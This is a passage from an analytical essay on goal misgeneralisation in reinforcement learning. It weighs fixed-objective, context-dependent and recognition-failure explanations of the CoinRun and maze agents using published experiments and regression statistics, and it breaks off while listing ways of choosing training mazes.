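*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* raises the same concern about its own model, which explains behaviour through a few hidden variables. With enough variables, the model could trivially reproduce anything an agent does, since in the extreme case the variables could be all the parameters of the agent's network. The paper's simpler scoring model does compress behaviour, using 24 scores to cover 276 pairs of objects.

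Counting parameters is a rough guide, though, because the count leaves out the analyst's freedom to choose which features to include. Someone who tries eleven features of a maze and keeps three, as Mini and colleagues did, has had more chances to find a good fit than someone who tries only three. Testing predictions on entirely new mazes helps guard against this, provided the analyst chooses the features first.

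A second kind of evidence would be a switch between goals that no simple composite objective can produce. For example, two mazes could have the same path length from the decision square to the cheese and the same path length from there to the corner. An agent that weighs discounted payoffs should make the same choice in both. If an agent reliably goes to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in the other, no combination of weights and discount can explain its behavior. Some other difference between the mazes must be affecting the choice. It could be the straight-line distance to the cheese, the shape of the walls or a feature that an observer wouldn't think to check.

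Trained agents act partly at random, so the test needs many matched pairs of mazes. A defender of the fixed objective can still add a simple term for the feature that made the difference, as long as the revised objective predicts new cases. But if that term makes the value of the cheese depend on the maze, the objective has become a mapping from context to goal, and the two accounts differ mostly in wording.

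The third kind of evidence comes from inside the network. The expression π(a | s, b(c)) suggests that one part of the agent selects a target and another navigates to it. If these parts are separable, overwriting the target should redirect the agent without damaging its ability to navigate.

An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* gives a toy example with this separation built in. An assistant books flights for a user by scoring each one on its cost, its number of stops and whether it involves flying at night. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Her two past choices are also consistent with weights of 1, −5 and 2, and an assistant that learns those will book her expensive night flights. Changing the three weights redirects the assistant without retraining. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, for example, it picks the most expensive flight. But no weights make it look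 for the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for those. An editable target can therefore be limited to what the system already represents.

The assistant applies the same three weights to every list of flights, so its objective is fixed. Finding a separate, editable target inside a network would therefore not be enough to establish the binding reading, which also requires the target to change with the context when nobody is editing it. If the network has no separate, editable target, both readings may still summarise the agent's behaviour, but neither describes how the network produces it.

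### When the agent does not detect the coin

There is a third account, recognition failure, on which the agent still pursues the right thing but, as Langosco and colleagues suggest in passing, does not recognise it in its new place. To state this in the same notation, let o(c) be the context as the network internally represents it. The agent then pursues

b*(o(c)).

The binding is what the designers intended, but its input is wrong. In training, o(c) captured everything relevant about c, so the agent reached the coin. In a new level, o(c) might omit the coin or place it in its usual position by the wall.

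From the outside, this looks exactly like a wrong binding, because the agent takes the same path to the wrong goal whether the error arose in o or in b. It can also look like a fixed wrong objective. An agent that detects no coin still has to go somewhere, and if the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, going right is a sensible default. All three accounts can therefore explain an agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level.

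The three explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the coin is made easier to detect. If the agent fails to recognize the coin, the change should bring the agent back to it. If the agent has a fixed objective of going right, the change should make no difference. If the agent has learned a wrong mapping from context to goal, the change might matter in some levels and not in others, depending on what the mapping responds to.

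Looking inside the network gives a sharper test. If some of its activations accurately track the cheese's position even in mazes where the mouse ignores it, the network has detected the cheese, and the fault must lie in how it uses that information. Researchers could also write a false cheese position into those activations. If the problem is purely a failure of recognition, the mouse should go to the false position whenever the edit succeeds. If the mouse has a fixed preference for the corner, it should still go to the corner. If it has a context-dependent binding, it should go to the false position in some mazes but not in others.

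Even this test assumes that perception and goal selection are separate stages, which may not be true of a trained network. When Mini and colleagues subtracted a particular pattern from their network's activations, the effect was often the same as if the network had not perceived the cheese. The edit could have hidden the cheese from the rest of the network or removed the cheese's influence on where the mouse goes, and the mouse would ignore the cheese either way.

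## Whether the coin affects the CoinRun agent

A single objective describes the CoinRun agent well enough unless something in a test level changes what it heads for. The agent runs past some coins and collects many others, which leaves it unclear whether the coin affects what it heads for. It has to cross the whole level to reach the right-hand end, so it often bumps into the coin on the way. Armstrong and colleagues wrote a simple program that moved right, jumped right or moved down to the right at random, and it collected the coin in 55.50% of levels where the coin was placed at random.

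### Hiding the coin

A cleaner comparison is between the same agents with the coin visible and with it invisible. For *Goal Misgeneralization*, the DeepMind group trained agents from ten random starting points with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin and measured average reward over 1,000 episodes in each condition. The rewards were nearly identical. An agent that steered towards visible coins should have earned less when the coins were invisible, so these agents probably collected coins only when they happened to run into them.

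Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison but got a slightly different result. They calculated how often a "fully misgeneralizing" policy, which treats the coin as invisible, would hit the coin by accident, and therefore how often it would miss. Their agent misgeneralized slightly less often than this policy would, even though the coin had been at the end of every training level.

This could mean that the coin attracts the agent a little, but the measure allows another explanation. On a test level, the agent either collects the coin (with probability g), misses it and reaches the end (m), or dies or gets stuck before doing either (f). These add up to 1, so

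m = 1 − g − f.

Langosco's group counted only m as goal misgeneralization. A visible coin could lower m by attracting the agent, which would raise g. It could also disrupt the agent's movement, because a coin in the middle of a level is unfamiliar, and so lower m while raising f. The group reported f for levels like those in training but not for the levels with moved coins, so their figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

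The two groups also trained different agents. Langosco's group used the PPO algorithm to train a network without memory on 100,000 levels. The DeepMind group used the V-MPO algorithm to train a network with memory on levels from a pool of almost 100 million. The DeepMind group placed the coin by choosing a horizontal position and dropping it until it landed on something solid, whereas Langosco's group used any accessible spot. If DeepMind's method put more coins slightly off the agent's route, a weak attraction to the coin would have been easier to notice.

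For a third result, Armstrong's group trained a standard agent as Langosco's group had. It collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, 3.63 percentage points more than their random rightward mover. The sampling error on the agent's score is only about 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the random mover not only ignores coins, it is also less skilled. It runs into monsters and lava that the trained agent avoids, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong's group consider it plausible that this explains the whole difference. They also note that their scores aren't comparable with those of Langosco's group, who used a different baseline.

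| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Goal Misgeneralization* | The same agents with the coin invisible | Nearly identical reward |
| Langosco and colleagues | Estimated rate for a policy that ignores the coin | Slightly less misgeneralization than the estimate |
| Armstrong and colleagues | A program that moves right at random | 59.13% of coins, against 55.50% |

An agent that reaches the end of a level without the coin can have hundreds of steps left to go back for it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, set a limit of 1,000 steps per level, and Langosco and colleagues show a run in which the agent was already beside the end wall at about step 35. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, however, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The videos released with *Goal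 Misgeneralization* also show agents that reach the end and earn nothing before time runs out.

This behaviour counts against a composite objective in which the coin has a small weight. Suppose the agent gets most of its imagined payoff for reaching the right-hand end and a little for the coin. Once it reaches the end, it can gain only from the coin, so even a tiny weight should make it go back. A defender of this hypothesis could reply that the agent gets a payoff for every step it spends at the end, or that it has lost its competence there because training episodes stopped at that point. The simpler explanation is that the coin has no weight.

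Average reward could still hide an effect if a visible coin attracted the agent in some levels and repelled it in others, because the gains and losses could cancel out. The binding reading allows for this, and running the same agent through each level twice, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible, would reveal it. The published runs show no sign of this pattern. Terrain and monsters change the agent's path, and in one of Armstrong's examples monsters kept it stuck on the left, but none of the groups describes an identifiable kind of level in which the agent heads for something else.

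### Whether the network registers the coin

An agent could ignore the coin because it has no use for it or because its network doesn't detect it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found evidence on this while testing a remedy in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They let a standard CoinRun agent hand control to an expert, a second agent trained with coins in random places, whenever the first agent seemed uncertain, for example when no action had a high probability.

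Trinh and colleagues hoped that the agent would ask for help when it met a coin in the middle of a level. It rarely did, and asked most often at the far right wall. They suggest that the agent notices there that the coin is missing. If so, the coin does affect the network, but only by its absence from the usual place. A simpler possibility is that the agent has almost never stood at the wall, because in training the level ended when it collected the coin there. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when uncertain, probably because it brought the expert in before the agent had passed the coin.

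Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers to decide when the expert should take over. The first received the screen as input, and the second received only the activations in the second-to-last layer of the agent's policy, which summarise the screen so that the policy can choose an action. The first controller called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. The second controller seemed to respond to ledges, where a well-aimed jump often leads to a coin, and the researchers concluded that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

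The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Ledges may have been so useful to the controller that it never learned to use a faint coin signal. The second-to-last layer is also where a policy is most likely to have discarded information that doesn't affect its next action, so earlier layers might still encode the coin. Training a classifier to detect the coin from each layer would be a more direct test.

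Even so, the result fits the invisible-coin test, since the coin can't influence the agent's actions if information about it never reaches the last layers. The result doesn't show whether the agent has a fixed objective of going right or fails to recognize the coin. Distinguishing the two would still require a test with a coin that is easier to detect.

Experiments suggest that a CoinRun agent does depend on seeing hazards. In *Understanding RL Vision*, an interpretability study of an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun, researchers edited the network's weights by hand to blind it to certain hazards. They then checked which hazards made the edited agents fail, and found no other change in behaviour. Hiding the coin did not harm the DeepMind agents' performance to a comparable degree.

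### An actor that goes right and a critic that expects reward at the wall

"Go right" and "go to the end wall" both describe an agent that ignores the coin. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues built an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent whose objective was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through, but this agent did neither in 114 runs. If it had a 2.6% chance of stopping in each run, it would go 114 runs without stopping only about 5% of the time, so it rarely stops, if at all.

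The test favours "move right" over "go to the wall", but it doesn't distinguish "always travel right" from "go to the end of the level", since both fit an agent that continues through a permeable wall. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about which goals training selects, points out that these two goals would lead to different behaviour if the end of the level were somewhere other than the right-hand edge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the agent's goal as "go to the end of the level", which is a reasonable summary of its behaviour in ordinary levels but more specific than the evidence supports.

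The wall matters more to another part of the network. PPO trains two outputs together. The actor gives the probability of each action, and the critic predicts how much discounted reward will follow. Training pushes the critic's prediction V(o) for an observation o towards the reward that actually follows. It then uses the critic to judge the actor's choices. In the simplest version, an action that yields reward r and leads to observation o′ gets the score

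A = r + γV(o′) − V(o).

Training makes actions with a positive score more likely and actions with a negative score less likely. After training, the actor chooses every move, and the critic's predictions have no effect on behaviour.

Langosco's group examined the value the critic predicted for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. When they mapped which pixels the prediction was most sensitive to, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They caution that the coin might still have some influence.

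In training, the critic correctly predicted reward at the end wall, because the coin was always next to it and an agent there was about to collect it. The actor had to choose actions, and moving right was useful almost everywhere. It was never trained on what to do beyond the wall. A critic that predicts reward at the wall can therefore train an actor that simply goes right, which Langosco and colleagues call "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

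Later work gives a more general reason to expect such a mismatch. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compares networks in which the actor and critic share their visual layers with networks in which each has its own. On Procgen games, the separate actor's layers held 20% less information about which training level was on screen than shared layers did, while the separate critic's held 35% more. Details of a level can help the critic predict reward, but the actor can discard any that don't change its next move.

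Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. An actor that only has to accept or reject each part can reduce everything it sees to those two cases. Similarly, a CoinRun actor can ignore the coin if the terrain already determines the right move in every training level. The parallel is imperfect because the actor and critic in Langosco's network shared their visual layers. They still disagreed, so two outputs can differ even when they are computed from the same processed image.

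It is therefore misleading to say that the network has a single objective. If R′ describes the whole network, the critic's predictions suggest a reward at the wall, but the actor's behaviour suggests a reward for going right. A defender of the fixed-objective reading can restrict R′ to the actor, since only the actor moves the character, and this works while the network stays fixed. But if training resumed in levels with permeable walls, the critic would again help shape the actor, and the higher value it assigns to the wall could start to affect behaviour.

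However, the inconsistency doesn't support context-driven switching, which would require the same actor to pursue different goals in different levels. The actor and critic have different proxies, but neither proxy changes with the coin. The actor goes right in every level, and the critic predicts high reward near the end wall whether or not the coin is there.

### Why cheap repairs say little about either reading

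A small change in the training levels is enough to make the agent seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, placing the coin randomly in a different fraction of the levels for each. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger fractions reduced it further.

The reward at stake in that 2% of levels is small. Armstrong's standard agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins while heading right, so a similar agent would miss about 41% of them. At 10 points per coin, it would lose about 4.1 points per randomized level compared with an agent that collected every coin, or about 0.08 points per episode averaged over all training levels. By the argument in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a gap like this can leave a proxy-seeking policy in place, but in CoinRun that policy evidently did not reliably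 persist when 2% of levels were randomized.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the DeepMind group repaired the agent with even less variety in the coin's position. They trained it with the coin at one of three horizontal positions in the last 20% of the level, spaced 10% of the level's length apart. The resulting agent found coins anywhere in the level, including the first 80%, where there had been none in training. The maze agent needs a much wider spread of cheese positions before it stops relying on the corner.

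These results weaken one explanation of why the agent runs to the right. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that training favours simple goals because they constrain fewer of a network's parameters, so training can reach them in more ways. Going to the end is simpler than finding a coin, so training would favour it. But if simplicity does create this preference, it is weak enough for a few informative levels to overcome.

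Armstrong's group tried to fix the problem without using any reward from the new levels. Their proprietary method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first learned from training which situations brought reward. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins, saving images from the first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two hypotheses, that the reward was for reaching the right-hand end or that it was for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each.

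With the coin hypothesis selected, the agent trained on its own estimate of the reward for another 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in its original training. It then collected the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, and went back for it in a situation where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall. Another version, which used no human input, maximised the average of the two hypotheses, a composite objective that by design gives equal weight to the coin and the right-hand end. It collected the coin in 65.42% of the levels.

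The quick repair doesn't support the binding reading, on which the agent's target was separate from its navigation skills. A network with no separate target can also keep its jumping and dodging while further training changes where it goes. ACE's use of reward hypotheses doesn't support the fixed-objective reading either, because the researchers chose that form for the method, and it isn't evidence of how the original network chose its actions.

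The repairs that vary the coin's position are even less informative about the original agent, because they produce new agents from different training data. On the fixed-objective reading, the new levels favour "get the coin" over "go right". On the binding reading, they favour a rule that returns the coin's position over one that always returns the right-hand end. On the recognition account, they teach the network to detect coins away from the wall. All three accounts predict that varying the coin's position should help, but not how many varied levels it should take.

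Partly repaired agents would provide a better test. An agent trained with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels still misses some coins, and its failures might depend on features of the level, such as the coin's height or its distance from the wall. The binding reading would be supported if those features predicted which coins the agent would seek in new levels better than fixed weights on the coin and the right-hand end did. It would not be supported if the failures were mostly mistimed jumps.

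Two recent CoinRun studies kept the coin at the end of the level, so an agent that seeks the coin and one that only goes right could earn the same score. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained 3,000 agents on 20 levels each and tested them on 500 unseen levels to study whether a network's weights predict how well it generalizes. *ARROW* (2026) varied the game's backgrounds, themes, artwork and camera to study agents that learn a sequence of tasks.

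## What decides between cheese and corner in the maze

The maze is a better test of the two readings than CoinRun, because the cheese clearly affects where the mouse goes. The most-studied maze network reaches the cheese in most test mazes and heads for the top-right corner, or near it, in many of the others. Some property of each maze must determine the choice, unless the mouse is choosing at random.

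### Fifteen networks

Accounts of "the maze agent" often describe several networks as if they were one. Mini and colleagues list fifteen that Langosco's group trained, one for each n from 1 to 15. In each of network n's training mazes, the cheese was on a random free square in the top-right n-by-n block. The reward, the architecture and the amount of training were the same for all fifteen.

The n = 1 network is the mouse in the usual story, trained with the cheese always in the corner. Neither it nor the n = 2 network pursued cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 block. This is unsurprising for n = 2, because cheese in a two-by-two block is at most a square or so from the corner, so a mouse that runs to the corner usually finds it or comes close. The n = 5 network, which Mini and colleagues mainly studied, often did pursue cheese outside that block. "It learned to go to the corner" is therefore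 a fair summary of the n = 1 network's behaviour but not of the n = 5 network's.

Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear in training, then tested the mouse with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Larger regions helped, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, because the corner is an imperfect proxy as soon as the cheese can be a few squares away from it. On the full 25-by-25 grid, a 5-by-5 block covers 4% of the squares and a 15-by-15 block covers 36%. In a maze no more than 15 squares across, the 15-by-15 block covers the whole maze.

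Training the n = 5 network selected against running to the corner and staying there, but not against heading for the top-right region and looking for cheese on arrival. This is one reason the network's behaviour elsewhere is hard to predict.

### Predicting the choice at the fork

Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and ran the n = 5 network once in each. They discarded mazes without a decision square, in which the cheese is on the way to the corner and the mouse doesn't have to choose between them. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 block, where it had been in training. This left 5,239 runs.

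The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. Predicting that it always goes to the corner would therefore be right at most 28.6% of the time, and probably less often, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither place.

To find what separated the two outcomes, the researchers measured eleven features of each maze. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks (the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the top-right 5-by-5 block), measured both in a straight line and in steps along the path. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left of the grid. They then used 80% of the mazes to fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and tested its predictions on the rest.

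| Feature used alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right block, straight line | 77.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% |
| Cheese to top-right block, steps | 73.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 73.2% |
| No features, always predicting cheese | 71.4% |
| Decision square to top-right square or block, either measure | 70.8% to 71.2% |

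The six features that beat the baseline all had negative coefficients, so greater distance went with less cheese-seeking. Three of them kept their signs when the researchers combined features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.355 − 1.405x₁ − 0.577x₂ − 0.516x₃.

Here p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, x₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, x₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and x₃ is the straight-line distance between those two points. The size of the coefficients suggests that the distances are standardized. If so, p is about 79% in a maze where all three distances are average, and moving the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner, with the other two distances unchanged, lowers p to about 49%.

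With these three features, accuracy rises from 71.4% to 82.4%, which is about 38% fewer errors. Mini and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact coefficients and rely on their signs and stability instead.

### How much weight the three features can bear

Cheese that is far from the decision square in a straight line is usually also far away by the route through the maze. In these mazes, the two distances have a correlation of 0.886. When two features are this correlated, a regression can shift weight from one to the other and fit almost equally well, so even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading.

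The variance inflation factor, a standard check, measures how much a feature's overlap with the others inflates the variance of its coefficient. Values above 4 are a warning sign. With all six predictive features in the regression, every feature exceeded 4, and the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the top right, which are nearly the same quantity, had values of about 108. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistical work, gives the values for the final three features in the forum post *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023). The distance from cheese to corner had a value of only 1.05, but the two distances from the decision square to the cheese still had values of 4.64 and 4.66.

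The researchers also refitted the six-feature regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, and only the three chosen features had coefficients that never changed sign. For a further test on 200 random subsets of the features, the paper reports no sign changes for these three, but Peli reports a few for the distance from cheese to corner. Those may have come from subsets that also contained that feature's near-duplicate.

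When the three features are dropped one at a time, accuracy falls most without the distance from cheese to corner, from 82.4% to 75.9%. It falls only to 81.9% without the number of steps to the cheese, and to 81.7% without the straight-line distance to the cheese. Each of these last two features can largely replace the other.

The straight-line distance to the cheese matters most for the argument about fixed objectives, because a mouse that weighs discounted payoffs should respond only to the number of steps. But including this distance adds 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, or about seven mazes in a test set of roughly 1,050. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, Peli found that dropping it did not reduce accuracy, and called this the biggest source of doubt about the effect. The second batch replicated the other results.

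Results from the other networks are also mixed on this point. Mini and colleagues fitted the same three features to networks 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes for each.

| Feature | Coefficients across the 13 networks |
|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | Negative in all 13, from −1.212 to −2.286 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | Negative in all 13, from −0.276 to −1.606 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | Negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

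The zeros arise because the fitting method penalizes large coefficients and removes features that contribute too little. Samples of 550 mazes are also small for estimating these coefficients. In the small sample for n = 5, the coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese is about twice that for the steps (−0.745 against −0.348), while in the large sample for the same network, the coefficient for the steps is slightly larger. But the table shows that location still matters at n = 15, where the coefficient for the distance from cheese to corner is −1.726.

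Correlations like these do not show what causes the mouse's choice, so the researchers also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became much less likely to set off towards it. They measured the probability of the first move at the decision square, which avoids a problem with the main statistics. A mouse that moves partly at random has more chances to stray on a longer path, so path length could predict failure to reach the cheese even if it had no influence on the choice at the decision square.

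Peli reports a similar experience with edits that changed the distance from cheese to corner, and is confident that both this distance and path length influence the mouse. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese were harder to make, and their results were suggestive but hard to interpret. Mini and colleagues suspect that this distance matters too, but are more cautious about it.

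The distance from cheese to corner is also partly a measure of maze size, which was not among the eleven features. monte m, a member of the same team, plotted how often the mouse found the cheese against the cheese's offset from the corner in 10,000 mazes, and noted that only large mazes can have large offsets. In the plots, the mouse always found the cheese when it was in the top-right 5-by-5 block, and the relationship beyond that block was non-linear. monte m says this is not direct evidence of causality.

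The two accounts also differ on which mazes the main analysis kept. According to the paper, the researchers removed mazes with the cheese in the training block, but Peli reports the same 5,239 mazes and mentions removing only those without a decision square. If mazes with the cheese in the training block stayed in, their perfect success rate would make the distance from cheese to corner look more predictive of behaviour in unfamiliar mazes than it is.

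### Testing fixed weights on cheese and corner

In the earlier discounting example, the mouse went for the cheese when c − k was below a threshold, where c and k are the numbers of steps from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner. If the mouse has this composite objective, the regressions should show that a larger c makes cheese-seeking less likely, a larger k makes it more likely, and straight-line distances make no difference once c and k are known.

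The prediction about c is correct. Testing the prediction about k, the distance from the decision square to the corner, requires holding c constant. By itself, k is useless as a predictor, but in a large maze both the cheese and the corner tend to be far from the decision square, so a large k usually comes with a large c, and the two effects can cancel out.

In their first write-up, Mini and colleagues used four features to predict the mouse's behaviour in a different sample, where it reached the cheese 69.1% of the time. Their predictions were 83.3% accurate. The fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top right, had a positive coefficient of 1.326. The researchers had expected a negative one, because a decision square far from the corner looks less like the situations in which the network had found cheese during training. They wrote that the result confused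 them, and Peli later set it aside as a statistical artifact. But fixed weights would produce a positive coefficient, since a more distant corner competes less strongly with the cheese.

Peli's later tables contain a more direct test. Since the mazes have no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, and its length is c + k. Peli added this length to the three main features, which already included c. With c held constant, any effect of c + k has to come from k. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, and the added feature had a positive coefficient of 1.099.

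Fixed weights can produce the sign reversal that led Peli to advise against interpreting this feature, whose coefficient is negative when it is the only feature and positive in combination. When c + k is the only feature, its coefficient also reflects the effect of c, which discourages cheese-seeking. Once c is in the regression, the coefficient reflects only k, which encourages it. The 1.7-point gain is also more than twice what the straight-line distance to the cheese contributes. On this evidence, the composite objective does better than its critics acknowledged.

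The main problem with fixed weights is that they give no role to the strongest predictor in the data, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. If anything, they imply the opposite effect from the one observed. If the distances from the fork to the cheese are held constant, cheese nearer the corner usually means a fork nearer the corner. That makes k smaller, so the corner should win more often. But in all thirteen networks, the mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearer the corner.

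The first write-up illustrates this with two mazes. In one, the cheese was near the top right and the mouse made a four-square detour to fetch it. In the other, the cheese was farther from the corner and the mouse would not make even a two-square detour. Fixed weights can explain both choices only if the corner was more than two steps farther from the fork in the first maze than in the second. That is unlikely if the first fork was close to the corner, although a winding path could make it true.

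A more complex fixed objective might still work, and Peli describes one. Suppose the mouse receives some value at every step for being near the top right, receives a constant value for touching the cheese, discounts the future, and does not know that the cheese ends the episode. The mouse then gives up less value by fetching cheese that is near the corner, because it still collects most of the value for being near the corner during the detour.

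For a rough illustration, ignore discounting and let each step be worth 1/(1 + d), where d is the mouse's straight-line distance from the corner. A detour of four squares out and four back delays the mouse's arrival at the corner by eight steps, each of which would be worth 1 there. If the whole detour is about 3 squares from the corner, the mouse loses 8 × (1 − 1/4) = 6. If it is about 12 squares away, the mouse loses 8 × (1 − 1/13), or about 7.4. A mouse that values the cheese at 7 would therefore make the first detour but not the second, even though its objective is the same in both cases.

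This objective accounts for the effects of path length and of the distance from cheese to corner. With discounting, it can also account for the effect of k, because a delay reduces the discounted reward by less when the corner is already far away. It does not account for an effect of the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, but that effect may not exist. Its least natural assumption is that the mouse has not learned that the cheese ends the episode, even though reaching the cheese ended episodes throughout training. However, a network without memory may never have had to learn this, since nothing in training rewarded it for acting after it had eaten the cheese.

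Peli doubted that objectives of this kind would predict behaviour well in detail, but thought they were worth testing fairly. Mini and colleagues released their data, so the test would be simple. A model with fixed weights and random errors has two fitted parameters, one for the threshold and one for how sharply the mouse responds to it. Peli's objective has a few more, and the three-feature regression has four. Whichever best predicts choices in new mazes would be better supported.

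The regression favours neither reading. It could describe a rule that switches goals, making cheese the more likely target when it is near the corner or the mouse. It could equally approximate a single objective like Peli's. An objective that values the cheese less the farther it is from the corner would also fit, but then the two readings would differ mostly in wording.

### What the unexplained choices might be

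The three features mispredict 17.6% of the runs, about 920 of 5,239. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the mouse's moves are drawn at random from probabilities the network outputs. If the mouse went to the cheese 80% of the time in every maze, no feature could predict individual runs with more than 80% accuracy. Running the mouse many times in each maze would show how close 82.4% is to the highest possible accuracy, but Mini and colleagues used only one run per maze.

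Other errors may come from the regression's assumption that each extra unit of distance changes the log-odds by the same amount. Plots by monte m suggest that this is not true for distance from the corner. Peli reached 84.5% with five features, so the three features leave out some useful information.

In some runs, the mouse may have been heading for neither the cheese nor the corner. The analysis records only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so it counts a mouse that stops in the lower right the same as one that reaches the corner. Mini and colleagues initially treated such cases as exceptions, but decided in their first write-up that the agent's goals were richer than getting cheese and going to the top right. This is a problem for any account with only two goals, whether the agent weighs them by a fixed rule or switches between them depending on context.

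A failure to recognize the cheese could also explain part of the pattern. A network that had seen cheese only near the top right might detect it less reliably elsewhere, which would make the cheese's distance from the corner the best predictor of whether the mouse goes to it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a forum post about the same network, describes channels near the output that seem to mean "go up" or "go left". Their directions lead to the cheese when it is in the training block, but often lead to the top right when it is elsewhere. This locates the wrong choice late in the network, but a failure to detect the cheese in earlier layers would produce the same directions.

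The post adds that some parts of the network push the mouse towards the cheese and others towards the corner, and that the mouse follows the stronger total push. This is compatible with fixed weights if the strength of each push depends only on discounted distance, and with a context-dependent rule if other features of the maze strengthen or weaken the pushes.

### Mazes that would separate the explanations

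Ordinary random mazes differ in many ways at once, so a better experiment would change one thing and compare the probabilities of the mouse's moves before and after. The predictions below are for the simple composite objective with fixed values for cheese and corner, for a pure recognition failure that depends on where the cheese is, and for a rule that switches goals.

| Change | Fixed weights | Recognition failure | Context-dependent switch |
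|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the path to the cheese, leaving cheese and corner in place | Less cheese-seeking | No change | Less, if the rule uses path length |
| Move the cheese nearer the corner, keeping both path lengths | No change | More cheese-seeking | More, if the rule uses position |
| Remove the cheese from a maze where the mouse usually ignores it | Moves at the fork shift slightly | No change | Either is possible |
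| Start the mouse partway to the cheese | More commitment to the cheese | No change in whether it notices the cheese | It may still turn back |

The hand-edited mazes already provide evidence on the first change. The cheese stayed in the same place, but the mouse went to it less often when the path was longer. Failing to see cheese in unfamiliar places cannot explain this by itself, although the edited walls might have affected how well the network detected nearby cheese.

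The second change is to run the matched-pair test of fixed weights described earlier. The 5,239 recorded mazes almost certainly include many pairs with the same c and the same k already, and a maze generator could supply thousands more. If the mouse chose differently in the two mazes of a pair, removing the cheese would help to distinguish a mouse that fails to detect the cheese from one that detects it and goes elsewhere.

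Starting the mouse at different squares tests whether its priorities stay constant within a maze. A mouse with fixed weights that prefers the cheese at the fork should prefer it more strongly as it walks towards it, because each step brings the cheese closer and leaves the corner farther away. In one maze described in the first write-up, the mouse was three squares north of the cheese but went to the top-right corner. Peli suspects that the mouse's priorities change with its position. Testing this takes more than statistics from the decision square, but researchers can compute the network's move probabilities for every square of a maze.

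### Moving only the cheese

One published experiment comes close to this controlled design. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests trained mice in 122 mazes with the same walls and the same starting square for the mouse, but a different cheese position in each, and maps how much reward the mice earned for each position. Some mice succeeded wherever the cheese was, others only when it was in part of the maze, and some had "blind spots", cheese positions for which they did badly.

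Blind spots are hard to explain with fixed weights if the mouse reliably reaches cheese on the neighbouring squares. Adjacent open squares differ by at most one step in their distance from the mouse, so the discounted payoff should hardly change between them. But the maps cover one wall layout and one training run per method, and they show reward but not where the mouse went instead, so a blind spot could be a failure to detect the cheese, a switch to the corner or a navigation error.

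These mice were new networks, trained to test a remedy. Their mazes were 13 by 13 squares, each square had a 25% chance of being a wall, and the proxy was the top-left corner. The cheese was in that corner except in a fraction α of the training mazes, where it was placed at random. Most of those exceptions were therefore "distinguishing" levels. The researchers varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 1.

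The remedy replaces average reward with regret, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible policy in a maze θ:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in any maze where the cheese is elsewhere, even if such mazes are rare. Minimax regret training therefore uses an adversary to choose the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest, and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

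If the policy can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every maze. It is therefore within ε of the best possible reward in any new mixture of those mazes, including one where the cheese is never in the corner. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when mazes with the cheese away from the corner are rare.

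In practice the adversary is only approximate. The study compared three ways of choosing training mazes:

- Domain randomization draws mazes from the fixed mixture, as ordinary training does.
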